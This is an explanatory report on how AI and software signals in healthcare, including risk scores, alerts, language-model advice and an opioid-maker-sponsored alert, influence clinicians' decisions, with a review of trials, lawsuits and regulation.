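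The closest evidence on how wording affects treatment comes from notes written by people. *When Words Shape Care* describes a study by Goddu and colleagues in which medical students and residents read about a patient with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. Those who read a note calling him a "sickler" were less likely to recommend opioid pain relief. The notes also differed in subtler ways. *Beyond Words* points out that the patient arrived "with 10/10 pain" in one version and "stating he has 10/10 pain" in the other, and the second wording makes the pain sound doubtful. The study supports the idea that a description can change treatment without recommending one. It doesn't show how large the effect would be with AI-generated summaries, which may contain less hostile language.

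No published trial seems to have randomly varied the content or wording of an AI-generated summary and measured the decisions doctors made after reading it. The larger trials measure other outcomes. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a 90-day trial in which 284 outpatient clinicians either received Epic's summaries or worked as usual. Its main outcome is how demanding clinicians find preparing for a visit, and its other outcomes include satisfaction and time spent on records. NYU Langone plans a randomised trial of note quality and time. Neither trial will show whether the summaries changed doctors' diagnoses.

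A suitable trial could start with real records and a tool that hospitals already use. The researchers would generate perhaps 20 summaries of each record, remove any false statements and ask a panel of doctors to choose the two that pointed most strongly to different diagnoses. They would then randomly assign other doctors to see one of these two, a typical summary chosen at random, or no summary. All the doctors could open the full record and would have about as much time as in a clinic. The researchers would record each doctor's diagnosis and orders, and whether the doctor opened the notes containing facts missing from the summary.

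The difference between doctors' decisions with the two contrasting summaries would show how far selection and emphasis can steer a decision. Comparing the typical summary with no summary would show whether doctors are better off with the tool. To test the effect of order separately, some doctors could read two summaries with the same sentences in a different order.

This trial would be much easier to run than a study of how doctors respond to rare wrong advice, because every case would provide useful data. If 45% of doctors ordered a head scan after reading summary A and 60% did after reading summary B, researchers would need about 340 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 34 doctors judging ten cases each, or somewhat more to allow for differences between doctors. The other two groups would need about 340 more decisions.

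## Whether the effect appears in working hospitals and clinics

Most experiments so far have used written cases, in which a wrong answer harmed nobody. They can't show whether the pressure of a real ward matters more than the extra information available there. To find out, researchers have to introduce a risk score or AI-generated prompt in a working hospital or clinic and observe the effect.

A field study might find that the signal changed what clinicians did, that patients did better as a result, or that clinicians followed the signal when it was wrong, and any of these can be true without the others. Suppose a hospital's software prompts doctors to stop prescribing sleeping pills to older patients. Prescriptions might fall while just as many patients break a hip, or fewer patients might break a hip even though a few doctors stopped a drug their patients needed. Only those few decisions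 could be evidence of automation bias, and most field studies don't measure them.

### Prompts and defaults that change prescribing

*Electronic Health Record Intervention and Deprescribing for Older Adults* (Lauffenburger, Sung and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts of this kind on 201 primary care doctors at an academic centre in Massachusetts. Their 1,146 patients were 65 or older and took sedatives or anticholinergic drugs, which can cause confusion and falls in older people.

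The researchers randomly assigned doctors to usual care or one of two kinds of prompt. Doctors assigned to "precommitment" prompts got a message at a patient's first visit asking them to start discussing whether to stop the drug, and a second message at the next visit encouraging them to stop it. Doctors assigned to "boostering" prompts got a message at the first visit encouraging them to stop the drug, and a reminder in their inbox four weeks later.

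| | Precommitment | Boostering | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose doctor stopped or tapered a drug | 36.8% | 34.3% | 26.8% |
| Likelihood relative to usual care (95% confidence interval) | 1.40 (1.14 to 1.73) | 1.26 (1.01 to 1.57) | – |
| Patients who died | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.8% |

This is good evidence that the prompts changed prescribing. With precommitment prompts, about one more patient in ten stopped or reduced a drug. But almost two-thirds of the patients in that group had no change, so the doctors clearly weren't following the prompts automatically.

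The trial is much weaker evidence that patients benefited, because its main outcome was prescribing, not falls or confusion. The death rates imply about 14 deaths with boostering prompts and seven with usual care. Chance could explain that difference, but the numbers are too small to show that the prompts were safe. Los Angeles Times' *EHR Behavioral Prompts Increase Medication Deprescribing in Older Adults* also reports that the trial covered a single health system and relied on its records, which may omit some changes.

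The trial also counted every stopped drug as a success. If the prompt led a doctor to stop a benzodiazepine that a woman was taking to control seizures, the doctor would have made a commission error, but the trial would have counted it as a success. Researchers who measure only whether doctors comply can't distinguish a good prompt from a bad one, such as the Practice Fusion alert that an opioid maker paid for.

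Software can also steer doctors without showing them a message. Wang (2026) followed outpatient prescriptions for 46 months at a Chinese hospital that changed two defaults. The software began filling in a low dose automatically and listing the recommended route, such as by mouth or by injection, first in the menu. Dose errors immediately fell by 39.3% and route errors by 46.3%.

Both kinds of error then rose again, by about 0.9% a month for doses and 2.5% for routes. At that pace, route errors would return to their old level in about two years. Seasonal variation may explain part of the rise, and the study had no comparison group to rule out other causes. The error counts probably also missed some bad doses, because a doctor who accepted the default for a patient who needed more might still have prescribed a dose within the permitted range.

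### Scores that lead to a conversation or a review

Some hospitals use a score to decide which patients should get more of a clinician's time. Manz and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at the University of Pennsylvania, published in 2020, with 78 cancer clinicians and about 14,600 patients. A machine-learning model estimated each patient's risk of dying within six months. Clinicians received a weekly email that listed their high-risk patients and compared how often they and their colleagues held serious-illness conversations, in which a clinician asks what matters most to a patient as the disease advances. Text messages then reminded them on the day of the appointment.

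The researchers ran a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups of clinics started to receive the prompts in a random order. Conversations took place at 15.2% of visits by high-risk patients with the prompts and 3.6% without them. In a longer follow-up, Manz and colleagues found that fewer patients received cancer drugs in their last two weeks of life, but did not find that more entered hospices.

Clinicians changed their behaviour, and some patients may have avoided futile treatment. The trial can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effects of the reminders and the comparison with colleagues, so a list drawn up by a senior nurse might have worked as well.

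A patient who will live for years but is wrongly listed by the model usually only has an awkward conversation too early, whereas a dying patient it leaves out may not have that conversation until it's too late, because her doctor puts it off. To find omission errors like this, researchers would have to look at patients who died soon after a visit although the model had rated their risk as low, and check whether doctors had the conversation with such patients less often than before the model was in use.

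Strombotne and colleagues studied a score that the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses to estimate which patients on opioids are most likely to overdose or attempt suicide. The department required its hospitals to have a team review the cases of patients with very high scores. In a stepped-wedge trial published in 2023, the researchers randomised when hospitals had to extend these reviews to a larger group. Patients in that group were about a fifth less likely to die from any cause over the next four months.

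Few trials of a score have shown such a benefit. But hospitals could already see the scores before they had to review the extra cases, so the trial tested the effect of compulsory review rather than of showing clinicians the scores. The score determined which patients the team reviewed, and the team decided what to do for them. A team that reads the whole record has a good chance of noticing that a high score is wrong, but it never reviews the patients whose scores are wrongly low.

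### Automatic calls to a rapid-response team

The Epic Deterioration Index, which alerts the nurse and doctor at Stanford, can also alert specialists directly. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a study by Thomas Nahass and colleagues of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. When a patient's score reached the highest-risk category, the software notified the hospital's rapid-response team, which brings critical care staff to the bedside.

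| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays with a rapid-response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

After the researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were, the odds of death were 18% lower than before (an odds ratio of 0.82). The unadjusted drop in the odds was about 24%, so some of the apparent improvement came from differences between the patients. The adjusted ratio implies that the death rate fell by 3.3 percentage points, to about 19.8%, rather than by 4.5 points.

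Even the smaller figure would be a large benefit, but a before-and-after study can't show that the alerts caused it. Better staffing or new treatments could also have reduced deaths over the same period.

A new alert system can also change which patients count as high-risk. Suppose 100 patients reach the top category before the change and 23 of them die. Nurses then start recording vital signs more often, so the software picks up brief dips and flags another 20 patients, one of whom dies. The death rate in the top category falls from 23% to 20%, although nobody's treatment has improved. Adjusting for risk reduces this problem, but only as far as the researchers' measure of risk captures the difference between the added patients and the original ones.

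The hospitals had also trained their staff and raised awareness of deterioration. The researchers credit the whole package for the fall in deaths, and a senior author said that the algorithm alone did not produce it. If they are right, another hospital that only switched on the alert might see little benefit.

### Patients just above and just below a threshold

Researchers can use an alert's threshold to separate its effect from everything else that changed. At Stanford, the alert was triggered at a score of 65. A patient whose score peaks at 65 is hardly any sicker than one whose score peaks at 64, and both are in the same hospital with the same staff. If patients at or just above the threshold do much better than patients just below it, the alert is the most likely reason.

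Suppose 30% of patients whose scores peak at 64 later have an emergency, and the risk rises by about one percentage point for each point of the score. Without an alert, researchers would expect 31% of patients whose scores peak at 65 to have one. If only 21% do, the alert has probably prevented an emergency in about one patient in ten. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design because researchers look for a sudden break in a line that should be smooth.

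The method avoids an easy mistake in analyzing hospital data, which is to compare all patients with alerts to all patients without them. Patients with alerts have higher scores, so they are sicker on average, and this comparison would probably make alerts appear to cause emergencies.

Gallo and colleagues applied the method in a study of 9,938 patients in four general medical units at Stanford from January 2021 to November 2022. They found that the alert and the meeting it prompted lowered the risk of an emergency (a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) by 10.4 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it applies to patients near the threshold. We can learn little from it about a patient with a score of 90, whose condition may be obvious to everyone.

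The Stanford study counted a rapid-response call as a bad outcome, but in New Jersey the call was how the alert was supposed to save lives. A doctor already at the bedside because of an alert may not need to call the team, so some of the reduction at Stanford could reflect who treated the patients rather than how sick they became.

This kind of comparison can even count harm from complacency as a benefit of the alert. Suppose that without any alert system, 30% of patients on each side of the line would have an emergency. The alert lowers the rate to 21% above the line, but nurses relax about patients who have no alert, and the rate below the line rises to 33%. The study would report a benefit of 12 percentage points, but only 9 of those points would come from fewer emergencies above the line. The other 3 would come from additional emergencies below it. To detect this, researchers would also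 need data on similar patients in a hospital that didn't use the alert.

Most of Stanford's alerts were false, which took up some of the clinicians' time. False alerts would be far more serious if each one led to a drug or an operation, and the threshold comparison wouldn't show how often clinicians gave unnecessary treatment unless researchers measured that separately.

### A sepsis score that followed the doctors

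Hospitals can adopt a risk score widely before anyone outside the company that developed it has tested it. Hundreds of US hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model when Wong and colleagues published an independent test in 2021, based on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. When they compared patients who developed sepsis with patients who did not, the patient who developed sepsis had the higher score in 63% of pairs. Chance alone would give 50%, and the figures Epic had given its customers were well above 63%.

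At the alert level that the researchers examined, the results for every 1,000 hospital stays were roughly these:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 158 |
| No alert | 44 | 776 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. The greater danger was that a doctor might take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

The model's inputs also included orders for antibiotics, which a doctor often writes because she already suspects an infection. Her suspicion could raise the score, which she might then take as independent support. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues found that the model did little better than chance when they used only the scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a common test for suspected sepsis. A study that included later scores would make the model look much better at prediction, but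 it would partly be measuring how well the doctors had predicted sepsis.

In 2022, Epic released a revised model that relies less on antibiotic orders and uses a different definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients. The 2021 results therefore don't describe the current version, but they show why a hospital should test a score using only information available before clinicians acted.

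### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The largest randomised trial of a language model in everyday primary care took place at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. In the trial, 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, treated about 9,700 patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Half of the officers had a tool called AI Consult, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o read their notes as they typed. The tool showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for a minor problem and red for a serious one. The officers could ignore any of its advice.

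The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The raw rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds were lower. The uneven spread of the two groups across the clinics may explain this. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic were more likely to return with the same symptoms whoever treated them, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

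The researchers estimate that the tool led to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Family doctors also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. They gave better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool, with odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71. But the trial found no difference in how often officers used antibiotics correctly for patients with fever, or in how they diagnosed or treated high blood pressure. Antibiotic costs fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

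Some benefits may take longer than 14 days to appear. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant with a whooshing heart sound that she would normally have missed. The tool helped her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Without the tool, the child would have gone home, and if he had stayed well for two weeks, his case would not have counted as a failure in the trial.

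The officers also left a lot of good advice unused. The reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed 195 of the 1,000 fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The reviewers thought the officer's decision was unjustified in 716 cases. They considered only 42 alerts unsafe or inappropriate, so at least 674 of the unjustified decisions came after advice they did not think was bad.

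This evidence from real patients supports the view that clinicians discount good advice too often. It also means that following red alerts could have done only limited harm, because officers who followed every one would have followed bad advice in only about 4% of cases. However, the reviewers worked from the written record, and an officer may have known that a patient couldn't afford a test without writing it down.

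### Better notes or better care

An earlier study of a nearly identical tool at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But reviewers' ratings can mislead if the tool improves what clinicians write more than what they do for patients. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues designed a study to distinguish better documentation from better care, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026).

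At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 health workers saw 660 patients. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. For safety, nobody used these plans to treat the patient. A physician independently examined the patient, provided the care and later rated both plans without knowing which was which.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's comments lowered that figure by less than one percentage point. The comments led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They did not help the workers test more of the patients who had these conditions.

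Academic doctors also reviewed the notes for 59 patients without meeting them. These patients were chosen mainly because the physician had thought the original plan harmful or had rated the two plans very differently.

| Plans for the same 59 patients | Doctors who read the notes | Physician who examined the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63.4% | 93.2% |
| Change after the model's comments | 15.8 points lower | 3.6 points lower (could be chance) |

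The academic doctors may have been right. They had more training, and they gave the model more credit for its advice on uncontrolled high blood pressure, which causes damage over years. But they could judge only what the health worker and the physician had written down. The "better diagnoses" in the Kenyan trial come from the same kind of review, so they are weaker evidence of better care than they appear.

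In the study by Abaluck and colleagues, the model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and these were about as likely to move a health worker's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's as towards them. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. They knew that their plans would not affect the patient, which may have made them less careful.

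### When clinicians adopt harmful advice

The clearest field evidence that clinicians follow wrong advice comes from an earlier version of the Kenyan tool, which officers had to open themselves. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. Each record contained the officer's first notes, the model's answer and the final notes.

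The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and classed it as a major safety concern in 37 and a minor one in 78. Inappropriate drugs were the most common problem. Officers appeared to adopt at least some of the harmful advice in 58% of these visits (fully in 25 and partly in 42), and did not act on it in the other 48. In 62% of all the visits reviewed, however, they made no changes because of the model. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

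Some officers may already have planned the wrong treatment before they saw the model's advice, so the 58% doesn't measure how often the model turned a sound plan into a harmful one. It also doesn't show that the tool did more harm than good. The model's answers reduced a risk in the officers' first notes in 118 visits, while harmful advice reached the final notes in 67. However, these counts give a slightly wrong dose the same weight as a missed emergency, and the researchers worried that officers adopted too much of the harmful advice and too little of the useful advice.

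### What a log would have to record

Hospitals usually know how often clinicians accept or override an alert, but neither figure reveals a harmful reversal. To find those, they would need more detailed records:

| What to record | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| The clinician's draft diagnosis and orders before the signal appears | Whether she was right without it |
| The exact signal, the software version and the time, including when no alert appeared | What the software told her |
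| Every change she makes afterwards, and which results or notes she opens | Whether she changed her mind, and whether she looked at the evidence |
| Later test results, or a review by doctors who can't see the signal | Which decision was right |

Software that reads notes as a clinician types could save her draft automatically, without asking her an extra question. The draft would still be an imperfect guide to her judgment, because many doctors write down a diagnosis only once they have made up their minds. If a score is displayed beside the patient's name all day, she may have no chance to form a judgment before seeing it.

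A hospital could hide the score from clinicians for a small, randomly chosen share of patients and compare decisions for those patients with decisions for the rest. The same method would detect omission errors. If clinicians order fewer necessary tests when they see a green light than when they see no light, the green light is making them less careful. Hiding an alert that already seems to save lives would be harder to justify, but introducing it in stages would avoid that problem.

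Most of the work would be deciding which answers were right. If about 4% of alerts are wrong, as in the Kenyan trial, reviewers would have to assess nearly 4,800 red alerts to find 200 wrong ones. To count only harmful reversals, they could skip the cases in which the clinician changed nothing. But to measure how often clinicians resist wrong advice, they would also have to review a random sample of those unchanged cases, because they include the ones in which a clinician correctly ignored a bad suggestion.

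## Who designs the signal and who answers for the decision

Most of the flawed signals described so far were accidental or created for experiments. But an opioid maker paid a US software company to design an alert that would increase opioid prescriptions, and the company introduced it in 2016.

### An alert that an opioid maker paid for

Practice Fusion gave doctors its electronic health record software for free and made some of its money by creating alerts for drug companies. In a deal that postponed its prosecution, it accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) as true and admitted seeking payment from an opioid maker for an alert that would increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids. These drugs act for many hours and carry a greater risk of overdose and death than immediate-release opioids. The document doesn't name the opioid maker, but Reuters identified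 it as Purdue Pharma, according to RACmonitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company*.

When Practice Fusion and the opioid maker began talking in 2013, they discussed using Practice Fusion's software to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioids, including whether they had a history of substance abuse, but they didn't pursue the idea. By 2015 doctors were prescribing lower doses as the dangers of opioids became better known, and Practice Fusion offered its software to counteract the drop in doses. The company calculated that an alert would bring the opioid maker 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

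The opioid maker's marketing department agreed to pay $959,700. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and wouldn't encourage doctors to use the company's products.

The alert had three stages:

1. It encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient's life.
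3. If the pain scores stayed at four or more, or a patient with chronic pain had completed the questionnaire, it told the doctor to make a follow-up plan and offered a menu of treatments.

The menu listed opioids, including extended-release ones, alongside physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and other options. It gave no guidance on which patients each treatment suited. While the companies were designing the alert, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a guideline that recommended non-opioid treatments over opioids for chronic pain and advised doctors who did start an opioid to choose an immediate-release one. Staff at both companies read the guideline but left its advice out. The opioid maker's marketing staff had requested the mention of extended-release opioids.

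The alert drew the doctor's attention to pain, then listed an opioid, a dangerous drug, as if it were just another option. It contained no instruction to prescribe one, and a doctor who read the screen carefully would have found no false statement to correct. To recognise the slant, she would have needed to know what the menu should have said about each treatment, and she had little reason to suspect that a drug company's marketing staff had helped write it.

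### What the record shows about prescribing

The alert appeared about 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019. Practice Fusion admitted that healthcare providers who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. The Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), which sets out the criminal charges, alleges that the alert led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. The company's admissions don't include that number.

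The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because doctors who treat many patients with chronic pain would trigger the alert more often and would prescribe more opioids even without it. Neither document reports whether anyone adjusted for this.

A poster the two companies presented at a symposium seemed to show the opposite effect. Opioid therapy appeared in 33.1% of care plans at the start of the study period and 20.2% at the end. But providers who received the alerts completed between 4,800 and 6,300 more care plans a month than those who didn't. If the total number of plans grew by more than 64% (33.1 ÷ 20.2 = 1.64), more plans included opioids even though the percentage that did fell. The poster also counted plans rather than prescriptions, and didn't report extended-release opioids separately.

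Suppose the true number of extra prescriptions was 50,000, or one for every 4,600 alerts. A researcher who examined 1,000 alerts would probably find none that had changed a prescription, and might conclude that doctors were ignoring the alert. But an alert that doctors dismiss almost every time can still harm thousands of patients if the software shows it often enough and it always pushes in the same direction.

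Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The settlement also covered thirteen other alerts that drug companies had sponsored, but the claims about those alerts remain allegations. The agreement required an independent organisation to approve any new sponsored alert. Practice Fusion later denied breaching the agreement, and EHRIntelligence reports that the dispute ended in 2022 with a $200,000 fine and an eleven-week extension of the agreement.

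Prosecutors relied on the anti-kickback law, which concerns whether someone paid for a signal, not the signal's quality. That law would not have applied if Practice Fusion had produced the same menu through carelessness and nobody had paid for it.

### Insurers' predictions and batch review

A signal can also affect care through clinicians who never meet the patient. US health insurers employ doctors and nurses to decide whether treatment is necessary enough to pay for, and software increasingly guides or sorts those decisions.

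naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for older patients' care against their own doctors' advice. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and says that it only guides the people who plan care. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. He did not decide whether the allegations were true.

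The lawsuit alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate, because about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients who lost their cover appeal. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate reveals little about how many of the other denials were wrong. The low appeal rate, if accurate, does suggest that appeals would correct very few of the tool's mistakes.

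According to a 2023 investigation by the news site STAT, naviHealth set its employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. For an average stay of 20 days, that is about five hours. An employee who thought a patient needed another week could still say so, but doing so would hurt her own results. If the report is accurate, her agreement with the tool would be very weak evidence that she thought it was right.

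Speed can have the same effect as a target. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months using a system called PxDx, which flagged claims whose diagnosis wasn't on a list of approved reasons for the test or treatment. The doctors signed the rejections in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 claims take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

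Cigna disputes this account. It says PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures that patients have already had. Patients sued in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of their case go ahead, again without deciding whether the allegations were true.

"Automation bias" is probably the wrong term for a doctor signing a rejection in 1.2 seconds. The term means letting software replace one's own judgment, but her job didn't give her time to read the patient's record and form one.

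### Why it is easier to agree

Disagreeing with software takes doctors extra time and exposes them to legal risk, even though hospitals don't usually set targets for agreement. The endocrinologist who doubted a cancer flag would face both problems. If she accepted a flag that turned out to be wrong, she could at least say she had followed the software.

A 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors in a malpractice case suggests that whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects who gets the blame. Nearly 75% of the jurors found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. If the two groups were about the same size, the 22-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so chance is unlikely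 to explain it. A real jury would also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, which could make the difference larger or smaller.

A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk by having radiologists read every scan twice. It's less clear that patients would benefit, since reading the scans first seemed to make the veterinary radiologists more cautious about the AI but no better at spotting its mistakes. The second reading also takes time the AI was supposed to save. Slightly more than half the jurors still found a breach, so even a radiologist who read the scan twice would have had reason to worry about overriding the flag.

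### Telling physicians that they are responsible

Many people expect clinicians to check software more carefully if they know they will answer for the result. Liu and Wu tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026). They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed the results of the 96 who passed attention checks.

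Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and could change a diagnosis if the AI disagreed with it. Before starting, three of the groups read a statement about how responsibility was divided between the physician and the AI's developers. One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and another that the physician and the developers shared responsibility equally. The third group, which had "dynamic" responsibility, also saw reminders about responsibility whenever the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group read no statement.

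| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – | 0.15 |
| Full | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) | 0.19 |
| Equal | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) | 0.38 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | +12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) | 0.04 |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference, although the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. This is some evidence against relying on liability to make clinicians vigilant. Physicians who shared responsibility equally seemed less accurate, though this could be due to chance, and their confidence matched their accuracy much less closely. They may have made less effort because they thought someone else was also responsible.

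The good result for dynamic responsibility may have come mainly from showing physicians which cases to reconsider. The message appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed, and one that didn't mention blame might have worked as well. When the two agreed, the software moved straight to the next case, so nobody reconsidered mistakes that both had made, and the study didn't test that danger.

The responsibility was also imaginary, because these physicians had no patients to harm and nobody could sue them. Each group had only 24 physicians, and a hospital should change its contracts only if the difference between the groups is larger than chance alone would produce. The difference for dynamic responsibility was that large, but the lower end of its confidence interval is only about four points.

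### US rules for software that a clinician can check

Developers and hospitals can argue that a flawed signal does little harm if a clinician makes the final decision. AHRQ calls this clinician the "final filter", though not always a reliable one. US law nevertheless treats the clinician's review as a reason to regulate some software less strictly.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device, and so escapes review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four conditions:

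1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's guidance on how it interprets these conditions isn't legally binding. The agency published a final version in September 2022, revised it on 6 January 2026 and reissued the revision on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA did not seek public comment on the revision, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

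The 2022 version discussed automation bias under the third condition. It said that clinicians are more likely to rely too heavily on a single answer than on a list of options, and that they have too little time to consider anything else when a decision is urgent. Software that gave one specific answer or supported an urgent decision therefore failed the condition and counted as a device.

The 2026 version moved automation bias and urgency to the fourth condition, according to slides by two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. A single specific answer still fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules for devices. The guidance and slides give these examples:

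| Signal | Position under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Warning that two drugs interact | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |
| Summary of a patient's data, such as discharge papers | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |
| Prediction of future heart attacks and strokes from blood pressure, smoking and similar information | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
| The same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
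| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device |
| Software that detects an abnormal rhythm in an ECG trace | Device |

The guidance regulates both the signal and its display. The type of signal largely determines whether the FDA will review it. For software it does not review, the FDA recommends describing in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it uses and how well it performed in tests. The guidance gives the clinician no new duty, but its approach depends on her using this information.

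The experiments give limited support to that approach. In the hotline experiment, recommendations influenced clinicians more than flags did, but the sepsis experiment suggests that a list isn't always safer than a single recommendation. CORA's physicians often accepted a wrong answer if a citation seemed to support it, so doctors who can review the basis for advice may still miss a mistake in it.

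Urgency may also matter less than the guidance assumes. A ten-second countdown made pathologists rely more on AI estimates, but it did not increase their harmful reversals. The cost-based score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied disadvantaged Black patients even though nobody had to enrol a patient within minutes. A doctor has time to question a long-term prediction but may have to wait years to learn whether it was right, whereas she learns within days whether a sepsis alarm was right.

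The Practice Fusion alert might well have met the third condition, since it offered a list of options, but its maker would have had trouble showing that the list followed accepted guidelines. Faruq and Deoras do not include who paid for the software in the information they say a developer should provide, though a doctor would have needed to know that most about this alert.

The FDA expects general medical information, such as a guideline, to be accurate and "not omitting material information", but it doesn't apply those words to information about the patient. A clinician can check a summary of a patient's record for omissions by opening the record, but that would use up the time the summary saved.

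### The US rule against discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which can be anything from an AI system to a paper flowchart. Since May 2025, the rule has required hospitals and other organisations it covers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

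This rule regulates how an organisation uses a signal and leaves the display largely to the developer. Its main strength is that it doesn't depend on a clinician noticing the bias. It should catch tools like the race-adjusted lung function formula, since race is one of the inputs.

The cost-based score would be harder to catch because it did not use race. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the specific duty to look for risky tools depends on what inputs the tools use. A hospital could therefore fix every tool covered by that duty without examining the score that did the most harm.

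Small organisations may also have too few patients to detect a problem. Suppose a score leads a clinic to offer extra help to 30% of white patients and 20% of equally sick Black patients. The clinic would need about 290 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A developer with customers across the country could find it much sooner, but the rule puts the duty on the organisations that use the tool.

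### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias.

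The EU postponed these duties in an amending law that entered into force in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, including those for sorting emergency calls or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Until then, developers of medical AI have to follow the EU's medical device rules, but not Article 14.

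Article 14 mostly regulates how a system is designed, including its display. Another article makes the hospital responsible for choosing overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority could matter as much as awareness, because an employee who is allowed to reverse a prediction but loses her bonus when she does is unlikely to protect many patients.

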